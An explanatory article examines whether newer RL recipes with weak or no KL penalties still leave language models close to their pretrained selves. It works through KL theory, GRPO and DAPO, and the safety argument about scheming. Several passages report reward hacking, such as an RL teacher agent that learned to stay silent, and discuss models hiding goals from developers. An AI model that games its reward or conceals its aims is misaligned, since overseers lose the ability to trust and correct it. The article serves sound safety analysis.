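# More reinforcement learning and fewer KL penalties: do newer training recipes still leave a model close to its pretrained self?

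## What is the argument that reinforcement learning barely moves a model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The model produces an answer by repeatedly choosing a token and adding it to the passage. Developers set the network's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, in several stages of training. The later stages usually include reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and an update makes the better ones more likely.

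Some writers who are optimistic about AI safety argue that RL changes a language model only slightly, so its character still comes mostly from the human text it was first trained on. This small-update argument developed around the training recipes of 2022 to 2024, in which RL was usually a short last step. Recipes have changed a good deal since then, and whether the argument still holds depends on its exact assumptions.

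### From raw text to an assistant

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model's only objective is to predict the next token in web pages, books, code and other documents. Nathan Lambert, the executive director of Trillium Labs, has worked on several openly documented training recipes. In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training (everything that follows pretraining), he says that pretraining usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, which developers filter from a pool 10 to 20 times larger.

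Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given "The president of the United States in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained from the same base model, answers in two sentences about Bush and stops.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for much of that difference. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict the responses, token by token. RL from human feedback (RLHF) often follows. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and RL trains the language model to write responses that score well with the reward model. OpenAI's InstructGPT made this sequence standard in 2022. Its scale was modest, with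 about 10,000 examples for the fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the RL, according to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one; for code, it runs tests. Tülu 3 used RLVR in 2024 as a small final stage on about 10,000 prompts. In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, whose training centred on large-scale RLVR.

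### One step of RL on a mathematics problem

Suppose the problem is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 20 that are not multiples of 3. The answer is 147. The model in training, which RL researchers call the policy, writes eight complete attempts, or rollouts. The attempts differ because the model samples tokens at random according to their probabilities. Two reach 147, so the checker gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0.

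A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each rollout with its group. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct rollout scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. (The standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation.) The update adjusts the weights so that every token in a correct rollout becomes a little more likely in its place, and every token in a wrong one a little less likely. In symbols, with $x$ the problem, $y$ a rollout, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $A(y)$ the score, the direction of the update is

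$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

Then the step repeats with new problems and the slightly altered model.

Two features of this procedure make a small change plausible. The model writes its own training examples, so the update can only strengthen something it has already produced. If all eight rollouts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The checker also supplies very little information. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) points out that with pass-or-fail rewards the useful signal is at most one bit per rollout, so at most eight bits here. Supervised training, by contrast, pushes the model to reproduce every token of a worked solution, including wording irrelevant to getting the answer right.

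Neither feature limits how much a model can change over a whole run, though. Each update changes what the model will sample next, and a behaviour that was rare at the start can become common enough for later updates to build on.

### Measuring distance and ability

To say how far a model has moved, researchers most often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, as the average, over outcomes drawn from the first, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

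$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose a model opens its answers to some question with "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time, and after training it opens with "Yes" 90% of the time. The divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. The divergence of the old from the new is about 0.51 nats, and because the two differ, KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. If the new model always did something that the old one did once in a thousand times, the divergence would be ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats, and if the old model never did it, the divergence would be infinite.

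RLHF builds this quantity into the objective. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before RL, the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The second term is the KL penalty.

Ability is measured differently, with pass@1 and pass@k. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model gets right on a single attempt, averaged over many attempts, and pass@k is the share for which at least one of k attempts is right. The difference matters because a base model may be able to solve a problem but rarely do so. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students. Its pass@1 was 10% and its pass@16 was 30%. If the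 model had a 10% chance on every problem, 16 attempts would have solved about 81% of them, so it was solving a few problems fairly often and most of them almost never. After RL, its pass@1 was 19.3% and its pass@16 was 40%.

### The four premises

The small-update argument is rarely set out in full, but it rests on four claims:

1. An explicit penalty holds the model near its starting point during RL.
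2. RL is a small part of training.
3. RL selects among behaviours that the model already learned from text.
4. The starting point is a known model, shaped by human text.

The argument responds to an old worry that an agent trained to pursue rewards over long periods might acquire goals of its own and, if capable enough, hide them from its developers until it could act on them. Safety researchers call this scheming. If the four premises hold, a disposition to scheme would have to come from the pretraining text or arise during a slight adjustment afterwards, and proponents think both unlikely. They conclude that the model is still close to an imitator of human writing, and that developers can keep learning about its successors by experiment. In debates around 2024, people used the phrase "light RLHF", which had no agreed definition but was sometimes taken to mean RLHF that steers a model without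 teaching it anything qualitatively new. In that form, the argument doesn't cover training intended to make a model autonomous, and its defenders could grant that such training might be dangerous.

The penalty was standard practice well before anyone drew a safety conclusion from it. *Lecture 10* of the same course traces it to work on dialogue agents in 2017. Lambert's textbook gives an engineering reason for it. RL on a game traditionally starts with a random network, but a language model already has many abilities when RL begins, and optimizing the reward unchecked can damage them. A commenter on the forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* went further, writing that for a model which predicts the world well, staying close to existing data is "a very principled thing to do", because the feedback then only extracts a particular part of what the model already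 predicts. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) provides the mathematics for that interpretation.

The best-known statement of the selection premise comes from *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (2023), which says that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment teaches the model which range of formats to use with people. Lambert quotes this as typical of RLHF's reputation for "just style transfer". LIMA's experiment was supervised fine-tuning on about a thousand examples, so it is indirect evidence about RL. The persona selection model, a more recent account, applies a similar idea to character.

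*Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* argues that systems which learn by imitating people pose little risk of a catastrophe for humanity as a whole, in "stark contrast" to RL agents that plan over the long term. A language model after RL has had both kinds of training. Under the small-update argument, it counts as an imitator, which is reasonable only while the RL remains slight. Beyond that point, the paper's conclusion about RL agents becomes the relevant one.

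Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made a broader case for optimism in their essay "AI is easy to control". Steven Byrnes replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that "pretty much the whole essay would need to be thrown out" if developers trained AI in a substantially different way. His example was a brain-like system that learns mainly by RL, which is a bigger change than adding more RL to a language model. Defenders of the essay rejected the criticism, arguing that the case for optimism requires only that developers can directly optimise the network's internals, whatever kind of network it is. Byrnes's condition applies more directly to the small-update argument, since three of that argument's four premises describe a recipe that developers are free to change.

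### Three senses of "moving"

"RL barely moves a model" can mean that the model's output probabilities change little, that its weights change little, or that it gains no behaviour it could not produce before. There is evidence for each, but one can easily be true without the others.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that models trained on mathematics with RL had a much lower KL divergence from their starting model than models trained on it with SFT, both on mathematics and on other tasks. It also counted the tokens in a response that the starting model ranked differently. In one mathematics example, there were 15 such tokens for the RL model and 390 for the SFT model. In an example that needed no reasoning, there were 14 and 158. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that RL leaves many weights unchanged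 even when developers let it update all of them.

A small change in the weights can still produce a large change in performance. Morris and colleagues used RL to adjust only 13 numbers (26 bytes), rather than directly training the roughly 7.6 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each number controls a fixed pattern of change across the weight matrices, so many weights move, but only in a few preset directions. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised training with the same 13 numbers reached 83%.

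The size of that jump depends on the baseline, because a table in the same paper uses another team's score of 88.2% for the untrained model. The results on harder problems are more informative. The average across six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when RL trained only 13 parameters, and to 55.2% when it could change every weight. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, in which case RL would be drawing out an ability the model already had. Either way, the size of a weight update is a poor guide to how much a model's behavior will change.

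Many of a network's weights can also change without affecting any of its outputs, for example when the units within a layer are reordered together with their connections.

Output probabilities can also mislead because a few changed tokens can produce most of the gain from RL. Zhang and colleagues had a base model write answers to AIME problems, but substituted the RL-trained model's top-ranked token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. This happened at only about 4% of positions, yet it raised pass@1 from 10% to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from RL. The average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening, was enough alone to recover 35% of the gain.

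Two models can agree on almost every token and still write very different answers. Each token becomes part of the text the model continues from, so one different choice early on can change everything after it. Token-by-token comparisons don't measure this effect, because they give both models the same preceding text. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) used this kind of comparison and found that the KL divergence between base and RL-trained models is largest near the start of a response and falls sharply afterwards.

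Training can also change almost all of a model's outputs without adding any ability. For example, a model that answers English questions in French once in a thousand times could be trained to do so every time. Nearly every response would change, but the model could already write French before the training.

The safety conclusion is about a model's dispositions, meaning what it would do in situations that may be rare and that its developers may never have tested. None of the three senses measures that directly. The experiments here also used fairly small models and mostly mathematics problems, and low divergence on those prompts doesn't show how the model has changed on others.

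### Which changes in training press on which premise

A new recipe can weaken a premise of the argument without showing that models now move further. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models*, found that removing the KL penalty can give shorter responses and higher accuracy in relatively small models. That gives developers a reason to drop the penalty, but it is little evidence of where the model ends up. The growth of RL is harder to dismiss. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted on Willison's blog, wrote that RLVR "gobbled up the compute that was originally intended for pretraining". Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University, gives figures for that growth and for the length of agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many turns, for example by using tools. The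 table also includes distillation, which trains one model to match the outputs of others.

| Change since 2025 | Premise under pressure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | A penalty holds the model near its start | Higher accuracy without it in tests by Huang and colleagues |
| Longer runs and more compute | RL is a small part of training | Post-training and RL rise from 5% to an estimated 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute between early 2024 and late 2026, in a chart shown by Lambert |
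| Agentic environments | RL selects among behaviours learned from text | Software tasks at Microsoft AI with medians of 93 minutes and 249 turns per rollout, also from Lambert |
| Repeated distillation and RL | The start is a known model shaped by human text | Nine specialist models merged into Kimi K3 and more than ten into DeepSeek V4, according to Lambert |

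## What did the KL penalty guarantee?

The KL penalty is the only part of the small-update argument supported by a theorem. The penalised objective has an exact solution, so the reward, the reference policy and the coefficient β determine how far a fully trained policy would move from the reference. That distance depends heavily on β, and developers often chose small values, which let the policy move further.

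### The exact solution

For a prompt $x$, the policy that maximises the objective (expected reward minus β times the divergence from the reference policy) is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The new probability of a response is its reference probability times exp(reward/β), divided by $Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ is the sum of that product over all responses, so the new probabilities add up to 1.

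Lambert gives the full proof. The formula for $\pi^*$ implies that $\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+r/\beta=\ln\pi^*+\ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Suppose the reference policy shows some behaviour in 1% of its responses, and the reward is 1 for responses with the behaviour and 0 otherwise. With β at 1, the behaviour's weight is 0.01 × e, or about 0.027, against 0.99 for everything else, so its new probability is about 2.7%. If only β changes, to 0.1, the multiplier becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the new probability is about 99.5%. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so multiplying every reward by ten allows exactly as much drift from the reference policy as dividing β by ten.

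*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that human ratings were best with a KL coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. Reward models have no common scale, so these values don't transfer directly to other systems. Still, if two responses differ by one point of reward, the exact solution with a coefficient of 0.02 would multiply the reference policy's odds in favor of the higher-reward response by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Hardly anything would remain of the reference policy's preference between them.

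At every β above zero, two responses with the same reward have the same multiplier, so their probabilities have the same ratio in the optimal policy as in the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy is a thousand times more likely to reach a correct answer by ordinary working than by an odd trick, and the checker rewards both equally. The optimal policy is then also a thousand times more likely to use ordinary working. Under the reward alone, any mixture of the two would be equally good. This matters for the small-update argument because a program that checks answers leaves most of a model's behaviour unscored, and the penalty favours the reference policy's behaviour in the unscored part.

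However, a slightly higher reward can overturn that preference. If the trick scores 0.1 higher and β is 0.01, its odds relative to ordinary working rise by a factor of 22,000, making it about 22 times as likely. Keeping the old ratios doesn't ensure variety either. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that with a weak penalty and equal verifiable rewards, even the optimal distribution tends to concentrate its probability.

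### Reward as evidence

Korbak and Perez read the formula as Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. The reference policy is the prior, exp(reward/β) is the strength of the evidence for each response, and the optimal policy is the posterior, or revised distribution. In the example, the prior odds of the behaviour are 1 to 99, and the evidence multiplies them by e (about 2.7) when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

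Korbak and Perez argue for the Bayesian view by first considering training without a penalty. If one response has the highest reward, the best policy gives that response every time, a failure they call distribution collapse. They consider this a fault in the objective even when the reward is perfect, since a language model should still produce a range of text. The penalty changes the goal from finding a single best response to matching a whole distribution. They also acknowledge that the Bayesian view gives developers little help in choosing settings for a training run.

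Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) used the result in a safety argument in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They asked whether a model after RLHF still predicts text, but under some added condition, or has become an agent that pursues reward. They called the first possibility the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. If it is true, developers can look for a safe condition and choose rewards that produce it. If the model is an agent, it may keep pursuing its objective even if the condition changes. They wrote that a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true if the theorem held in practice. With no penalty, the update is infinite, as though the reward were "absolute truth".

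Hubinger and colleagues rated the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and described two ways it could fail. A model that predicts people needs some way to represent how they pursue goals, and training might repurpose it to choose the model's own actions. Or a complicated condition might be harder for the network to encode than a simple goal plus the ability to work out what earns reward. Even if the hypothesis holds, the reward may not determine which condition the model adopts. "This is a very helpful AI" and "This is an AI pretending to be helpful" could both fit the same training results.

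The theorem concerns only output probabilities, so it can't establish whether a model is a predictor or an agent. Two networks could produce the same distribution on every training prompt through quite different internal computations, and then behave differently on other prompts.

The guarantee also describes the end point of training, which a real run may never approach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with bigram models, which predict each token from only the one before and couldn't represent the target distribution exactly. Across eight random starting models, training with a KL term made almost all outputs valid but removed nearly all variety. The trained models ended further from the target than some other bigram models would be. Large language models are far more flexible, so the effect may differ in size for them. Hubinger and colleagues had noted a similar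 narrowing in language models after RL, and took it as a sign that real training departs from the Bayesian ideal.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested the penalty in an RLHF setup. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then trained policies against those. A policy's score from the gold model rose and later fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. At a given KL distance, the gold score was the same regardless of the penalty coefficient, so adding a penalty had much the same effect as stopping the run early. They set the coefficient to zero in all their other RL experiments, but warned that this result could depend on the training settings. If it holds more widely, models trained in this period may have stayed near their reference policies mainly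 because developers stopped training them.

### What a few nats allow

If a trained policy does at least as well as the reference policy on the penalised objective, its divergence from the reference policy is at most its gain in reward divided by the coefficient β. This is because the reference policy has no penalty, so the trained policy's gain in reward must be at least as large as its own penalty, which is β times its divergence. With rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most 1 nat when β is 1, 10 nats when β is 0.1, and 100 nats when β is 0.01. The limit holds whether or not training reaches the exact solution.

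To see how much freedom a nat gives, take a response that has a probability of one in a million under the reference policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give a formula for the cost of making one response more common while leaving the proportions among the others alone. If its probability rises from $q$ to $p$, the divergence is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

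If $q$ is one in a million, a divergence of 1 nat is enough to raise $p$ to about 9.5%, and 10 nats is enough to raise it to about 76%. Giving the response every time would take 13.8 nats. Gao and colleagues calculate that sampling 60,000 responses and keeping the one the reward model scores highest produces a divergence of about 10 nats from ordinary sampling.

The limit also applies to the average KL divergence over training prompts, so a policy can change much more on some prompts than on others. For example, the average is 0.01 nats if the divergence is 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand and zero on the rest. A low average therefore can't rule out a large change in a rare situation, which is where a disposition to scheme might appear.

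Rare responses create a further problem when the reward model badly overrates them. Raising a response's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds only about 0.013 nats of KL divergence. If a faulty reward model gave that response 10,000 points, the average reward would rise by 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows, a policy can get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence while being no more useful than the model it started from. The open reward models they tested seemed to have lighter tails, and a pass-or-fail reward avoids this failure because it has a maximum.

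### Why long responses add up

The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over responses the policy writes. A shift of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens and 60 over 6,000. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) uses the same sum to prove that if a policy deviates at a fixed fraction of positions, its KL divergence grows at least in proportion to the length of the response.

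A penalty on the total therefore restricts each token of a long response more tightly than each token of a short one. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm used for InstructGPT, subtracts a penalty from the reward at every token. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this may have discouraged long responses. DeepSeek wanted long reasoning, and the drawback of restricting it is part of the background to later recipes that remove the penalty.

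### Wording and plans

A common objection to relying on the KL penalty is that it keeps text natural without constraining what the text is used for. A policy could write a series of natural sentences that lead it to exploit a flaw in the reward.

Taken literally, this is an overstatement, because a plan is a feature of the response, and its probability can't change without some divergence in the response as a whole. But the divergence needed to adopt a plan depends only on how rare the plan was under the reference policy, not on how harmful it is. If the reference policy follows some plan 1% of the time, a policy that always follows it, and otherwise writes as the reference policy would, diverges by ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A harmless change of style that adds 0.01 nats per token would produce a divergence of 20 nats over 2,000 tokens.

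In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) give a small example of such a low-KL change. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral, an open base model, playing the student. The reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive. Instead of penalizing KL divergence, they capped it at 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program that rated sentiment scored each empty reply as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because Mixtral itself predicts more silence once a conversation has gone silent. With the 10-nat limit, the agent stayed silent less reliably. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of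 comparisons.

Lengthening the conversation under the same total limit lowered the divergence per token but didn't make silence less frequent, and with a 20-nat limit silence became more frequent. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers count total divergence. They also doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. If they are right, the 10-nat agent was within 10 nats of the model but further than that from the people the model had learned from. Their explanation is that a good predictor in an unfamiliar situation gives some probability to simple patterns that no person would follow, and RL can find those patterns. The penalty doesn't guarantee that an agent stays close to people, because it measures distance from a model of human text.

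The reply to the objection is that pretraining makes strange strategies hard to reach without a large KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings of tokens that one reward model would overrate. The best they found was so improbable under Llama 2's chat model that producing it 1% of the time would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence, for a gain of less than 0.03 in reward. This is good evidence about gibberish, but a strange plan in ordinary prose is a harder case, because the divergence depends on how many unusual choices the plan needs. Ten separate choices, each with a 1% chance under the reference policy, add 46 nats, while a single such choice that makes everything after it natural adds 4.6. The silent teacher was closer to the second case.

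A policy also has to produce a strategy before RL can reinforce it. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each rollout has about a 3% chance of appearing at all in 31,000 rollouts, which is one for each of InstructGPT's RL prompts. This does protect against rare behaviours, but the protection comes from short training and would exist without any penalty. It is weaker when a policy can reach the behaviour through a series of more likely steps.

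The objection is stronger when a model acts over many steps. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a policy to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, with a reward that put too much weight on the cost of the drug. A policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy still brought patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Small differences add up over time, and a penalty on the average difference per step can miss their total effect. At its best setting, a KL penalty on actions prevented the disastrous results of training without a penalty, but patients did no better than under the reference policy. Penalising differences in the situations the policy reached, rather than in its actions, gave clearly better results. Laidlaw and colleagues note that the two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot giving a single response,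 but expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

Penalising situations also has limits. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this in four gridworlds, which are simple simulated environments made of squares. In two of them, no strength of KL penalty ranked the intended behaviour above both the exploit and the behaviour of the reference policy, which was safe and already trained.

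### How much the anchor held

With β near 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty was a real constraint, since a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy would stay below 10% on average. With β at 0.01, the limit on KL divergence is 100 nats, enough for the model to follow almost any plan routinely. The penalty would rule out a behaviour entirely only if the reference policy gave it zero probability, and language models give nearly every sequence of tokens some probability.

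Developers also computed the penalty only on their training prompts, so it didn't directly limit changes elsewhere. And the reference policy, according to Lambert, is most often the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier RL checkpoint, so even a tight penalty may not have held a model close to its pretrained self. (Some long runs also replace the reference policy partway through.)

The KL penalty kept text fluent and favoured the reference policy's habits wherever the reward did not distinguish between outputs. But the small-update argument depends on a model's dispositions staying close to those it learned from human text, and the penalty could not guarantee that at the low coefficients in common use. Short training runs and the difficulty of finding rare behaviours probably did more to keep them close, so removing the penalty loses less protection than the argument's first premise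 implies.

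## Why did reasoning recipes drop the KL penalty?

Most RLHF recipes had a KL penalty, though often a weak one. During 2025, many teams that trained models to reason at length removed it. They reported that it hindered long answers and lowered scores, and removing it also meant they didn't have to run a second copy of the model. The evidence for these reasons is uneven, and one study found that removing the penalty reduced a model's general ability.

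### The penalty inside GRPO

Most of these recipes modify GRPO, the algorithm in the arithmetic example above. For each problem $x$, the policy writes $G$ rollouts, $y_1$ to $y_G$. Here $A_i$ is the score of rollout $i$, in the standard version that divides by the group's standard deviation. Token $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes

$$J_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,t}A_i\big)-\beta\,\hat D_{i,t}.$$

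Training maximises the average of these contributions, taken first over the tokens in each rollout, then over the rollouts and finally over the problems.

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. The two can differ because developers often make several updates from one batch of rollouts. The clipped ratio $\bar\rho_{i,t}$ is the same number, but kept between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With clipping, raising $\rho$ above $1+\varepsilon$ for a token in a good rollout does not improve the objective any further, and neither does lowering $\rho$ below $1-\varepsilon$ for a token in a bad rollout. Clipping limits how fast the model changes, because it compares the policy with a very recent version of itself.

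Only the last term involves the reference policy. $\hat D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence at one token as $u-\ln u-1$, where $u$ is the reference policy's probability for the token divided by the current policy's. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. If the current policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference policy gives it 0.25, then $u$ is 0.5 and the estimate is about 0.19.

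### DAPO, change by change

The best-known recipe without the penalty is *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. The name stands for Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, on 17,000 mathematics problems whose whole-number answers a program could easily check. With ordinary GRPO, the model reached 30% on the 2024 AIME, short of the 47% that DeepSeek had reported from the same base model, partly because of entropy collapse. In entropy collapse, a policy's rollouts on a problem become nearly identical, leaving few alternatives for RL to reinforce.

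To counter this, the team made the clipping asymmetric, raising the upper limit on $\rho$ from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaving the lower limit at 0.8. With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to near certainty without reaching the upper limit, but a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. The limit is therefore tightest on rare tokens, the ones that might begin a new line of reasoning. If a token's probability rises by the maximum in each batch, going from 1% to 50% takes 22 batches under the old limit and 16 under the new one. The team kept the lower limit because loosening it would let the policy push rare tokens' probabilities to zero.

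DAPO's dynamic sampling discards problems whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, since their rewards provide no learning signal, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Without this filtering, each batch would contain less useful material as the model improves, because all-correct groups become more common. Such groups can do harm when the objective has a KL term, because their only effect is to pull the policy back toward the reference. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, lists this among the reasons developers gave for filtering them out.

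The team also changed how the objective weights tokens. GRPO averages over the tokens in each rollout before it averages over rollouts, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. The model therefore learns little from good reasoning in long answers, and training barely penalizes long stretches of repetition or gibberish. DAPO gives every token in the group the same weight.

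Penalising every answer cut off at the length limit can punish sound reasoning merely for being long, so the team first tried leaving those answers out of the update. They then added a graded penalty, which is zero up to 16,384 tokens and rises steadily to one point at 20,480. A correct answer normally earns one point, so one that is 18,432 tokens long earns half a point.

DAPO has no KL term. The team considers the restriction unnecessary because RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far, whereas in training for long reasoning "the model distribution can diverge significantly from the initial model".

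DAPO's reason is odd if taken literally, because a limit on divergence only has an effect when the model would otherwise diverge. The team presumably meant that they didn't mind the divergence. They also had less need for protection against a faulty reward model, since a rule checked the answers. *Lecture 10* explains the penalty's shrinking role in the same way, saying that policies are much less prone to over-optimise verifiable rewards than learned ones. DAPO's reason matters more to the small-update argument than the deletion does, because it shows that people who train reasoning models expected the training to take a model far from where it began. The team gave no figure for that distance when they explained the change.

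With all the changes, the model scored 50% on AIME, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek's version. The team added the changes one at a time and reported the score after each:

| Recipe | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 |
| Leaving out truncated answers | 36 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Graded length penalty | 41 |
| Equal weight for every token | 42 |
| Dynamic sampling | 50 |

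The list has no entry for removing the KL term, so DAPO's headline result is no evidence that removal helps. The smaller gains on the list also call for caution. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one percentage point is less than a third of a problem. A change's apparent contribution may also depend on when the team added it.

### Tests with and without the penalty

Experiments that varied the penalty itself provide better evidence. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), another open attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's results, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a KL term in the objective, with a KL penalty in the reward, and with neither. The model trained with neither had the best average benchmark score, and its responses grew in length more freely. This is consistent with the penalty adding up over long responses.

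Skywork-OR1 is an example of how the KL penalty can stop a model from improving. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, its developers started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. With the KL term, the policy's divergence from the reference soon fell toward zero and its AIME score levelled off, and the developers left the term out of their final recipe. The reference policy here was the distilled model, so the penalty kept the policy close to habits acquired from DeepSeek-R1's RL rather than close to a base model.

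Longer responses aren't always better, however. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) applied similar training to translation. Without the KL penalty, responses first became shorter and then tended to lengthen, but most of the improvement in translation quality came in roughly the first 400 steps, before the lengthening. The penalty limited response length but not translation quality. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, removing the penalty could even make responses shorter.

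The trade-off also appears in agent training. TMax is a 2026 recipe for agents that work through a computer's command line. Its developers found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose a coefficient of zero, as *Lecture 10* recounts. Their runs were stable when tasks took fewer than five turns, and instability increased when tasks took more than ten. They attributed the instability mainly to a mismatch between the policy that generates the rollouts and the policy being updated. A penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't directly address that mismatch.

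These results support removing the KL penalty when the goal is a higher score on the trained task. But the two clearest tests each used a single 7-billion-parameter model and measured mathematics and similar reasoning. They provide little information about how removing the penalty affects the rest of a model's behaviour.

### Doing without a second model

The penalty also uses memory and computation throughout training. To calculate $u$, developers must keep the reference policy in memory and use it to score every token of every rollout. At two bytes per parameter, a frozen copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes. Scoring takes less computation than training because it needs no backward pass, the calculation that works out how to change each weight. By the usual rule of thumb, scoring adds about a third to the computation of each update.

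The compute needed for a KL penalty grows with the scale of RL. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on a recent model family, describes a 1.02-trillion-parameter model whose training uses 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens per step. A reference policy would have to score all of them. Zhang and colleagues' survey includes Group Policy Gradient, an algorithm that does not use a reference model, which they consider a significant advantage for training across many machines.

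Saving computing resources probably isn't the only reason recipes dropped the KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a final training stage with more than ten teacher models, and DeepSeek built a system to load each one when needed. A company that can do this could also run one reference policy if it thought the penalty worthwhile.

### What removal can cost

Light-R1 and Logic-RL, two other projects in the 2025 survey, kept the penalty and still reported substantial improvements. So did ProRL, a recipe for much longer runs. These results show that a model can improve a great deal with a penalty in place, but they don't show that the penalty helped.

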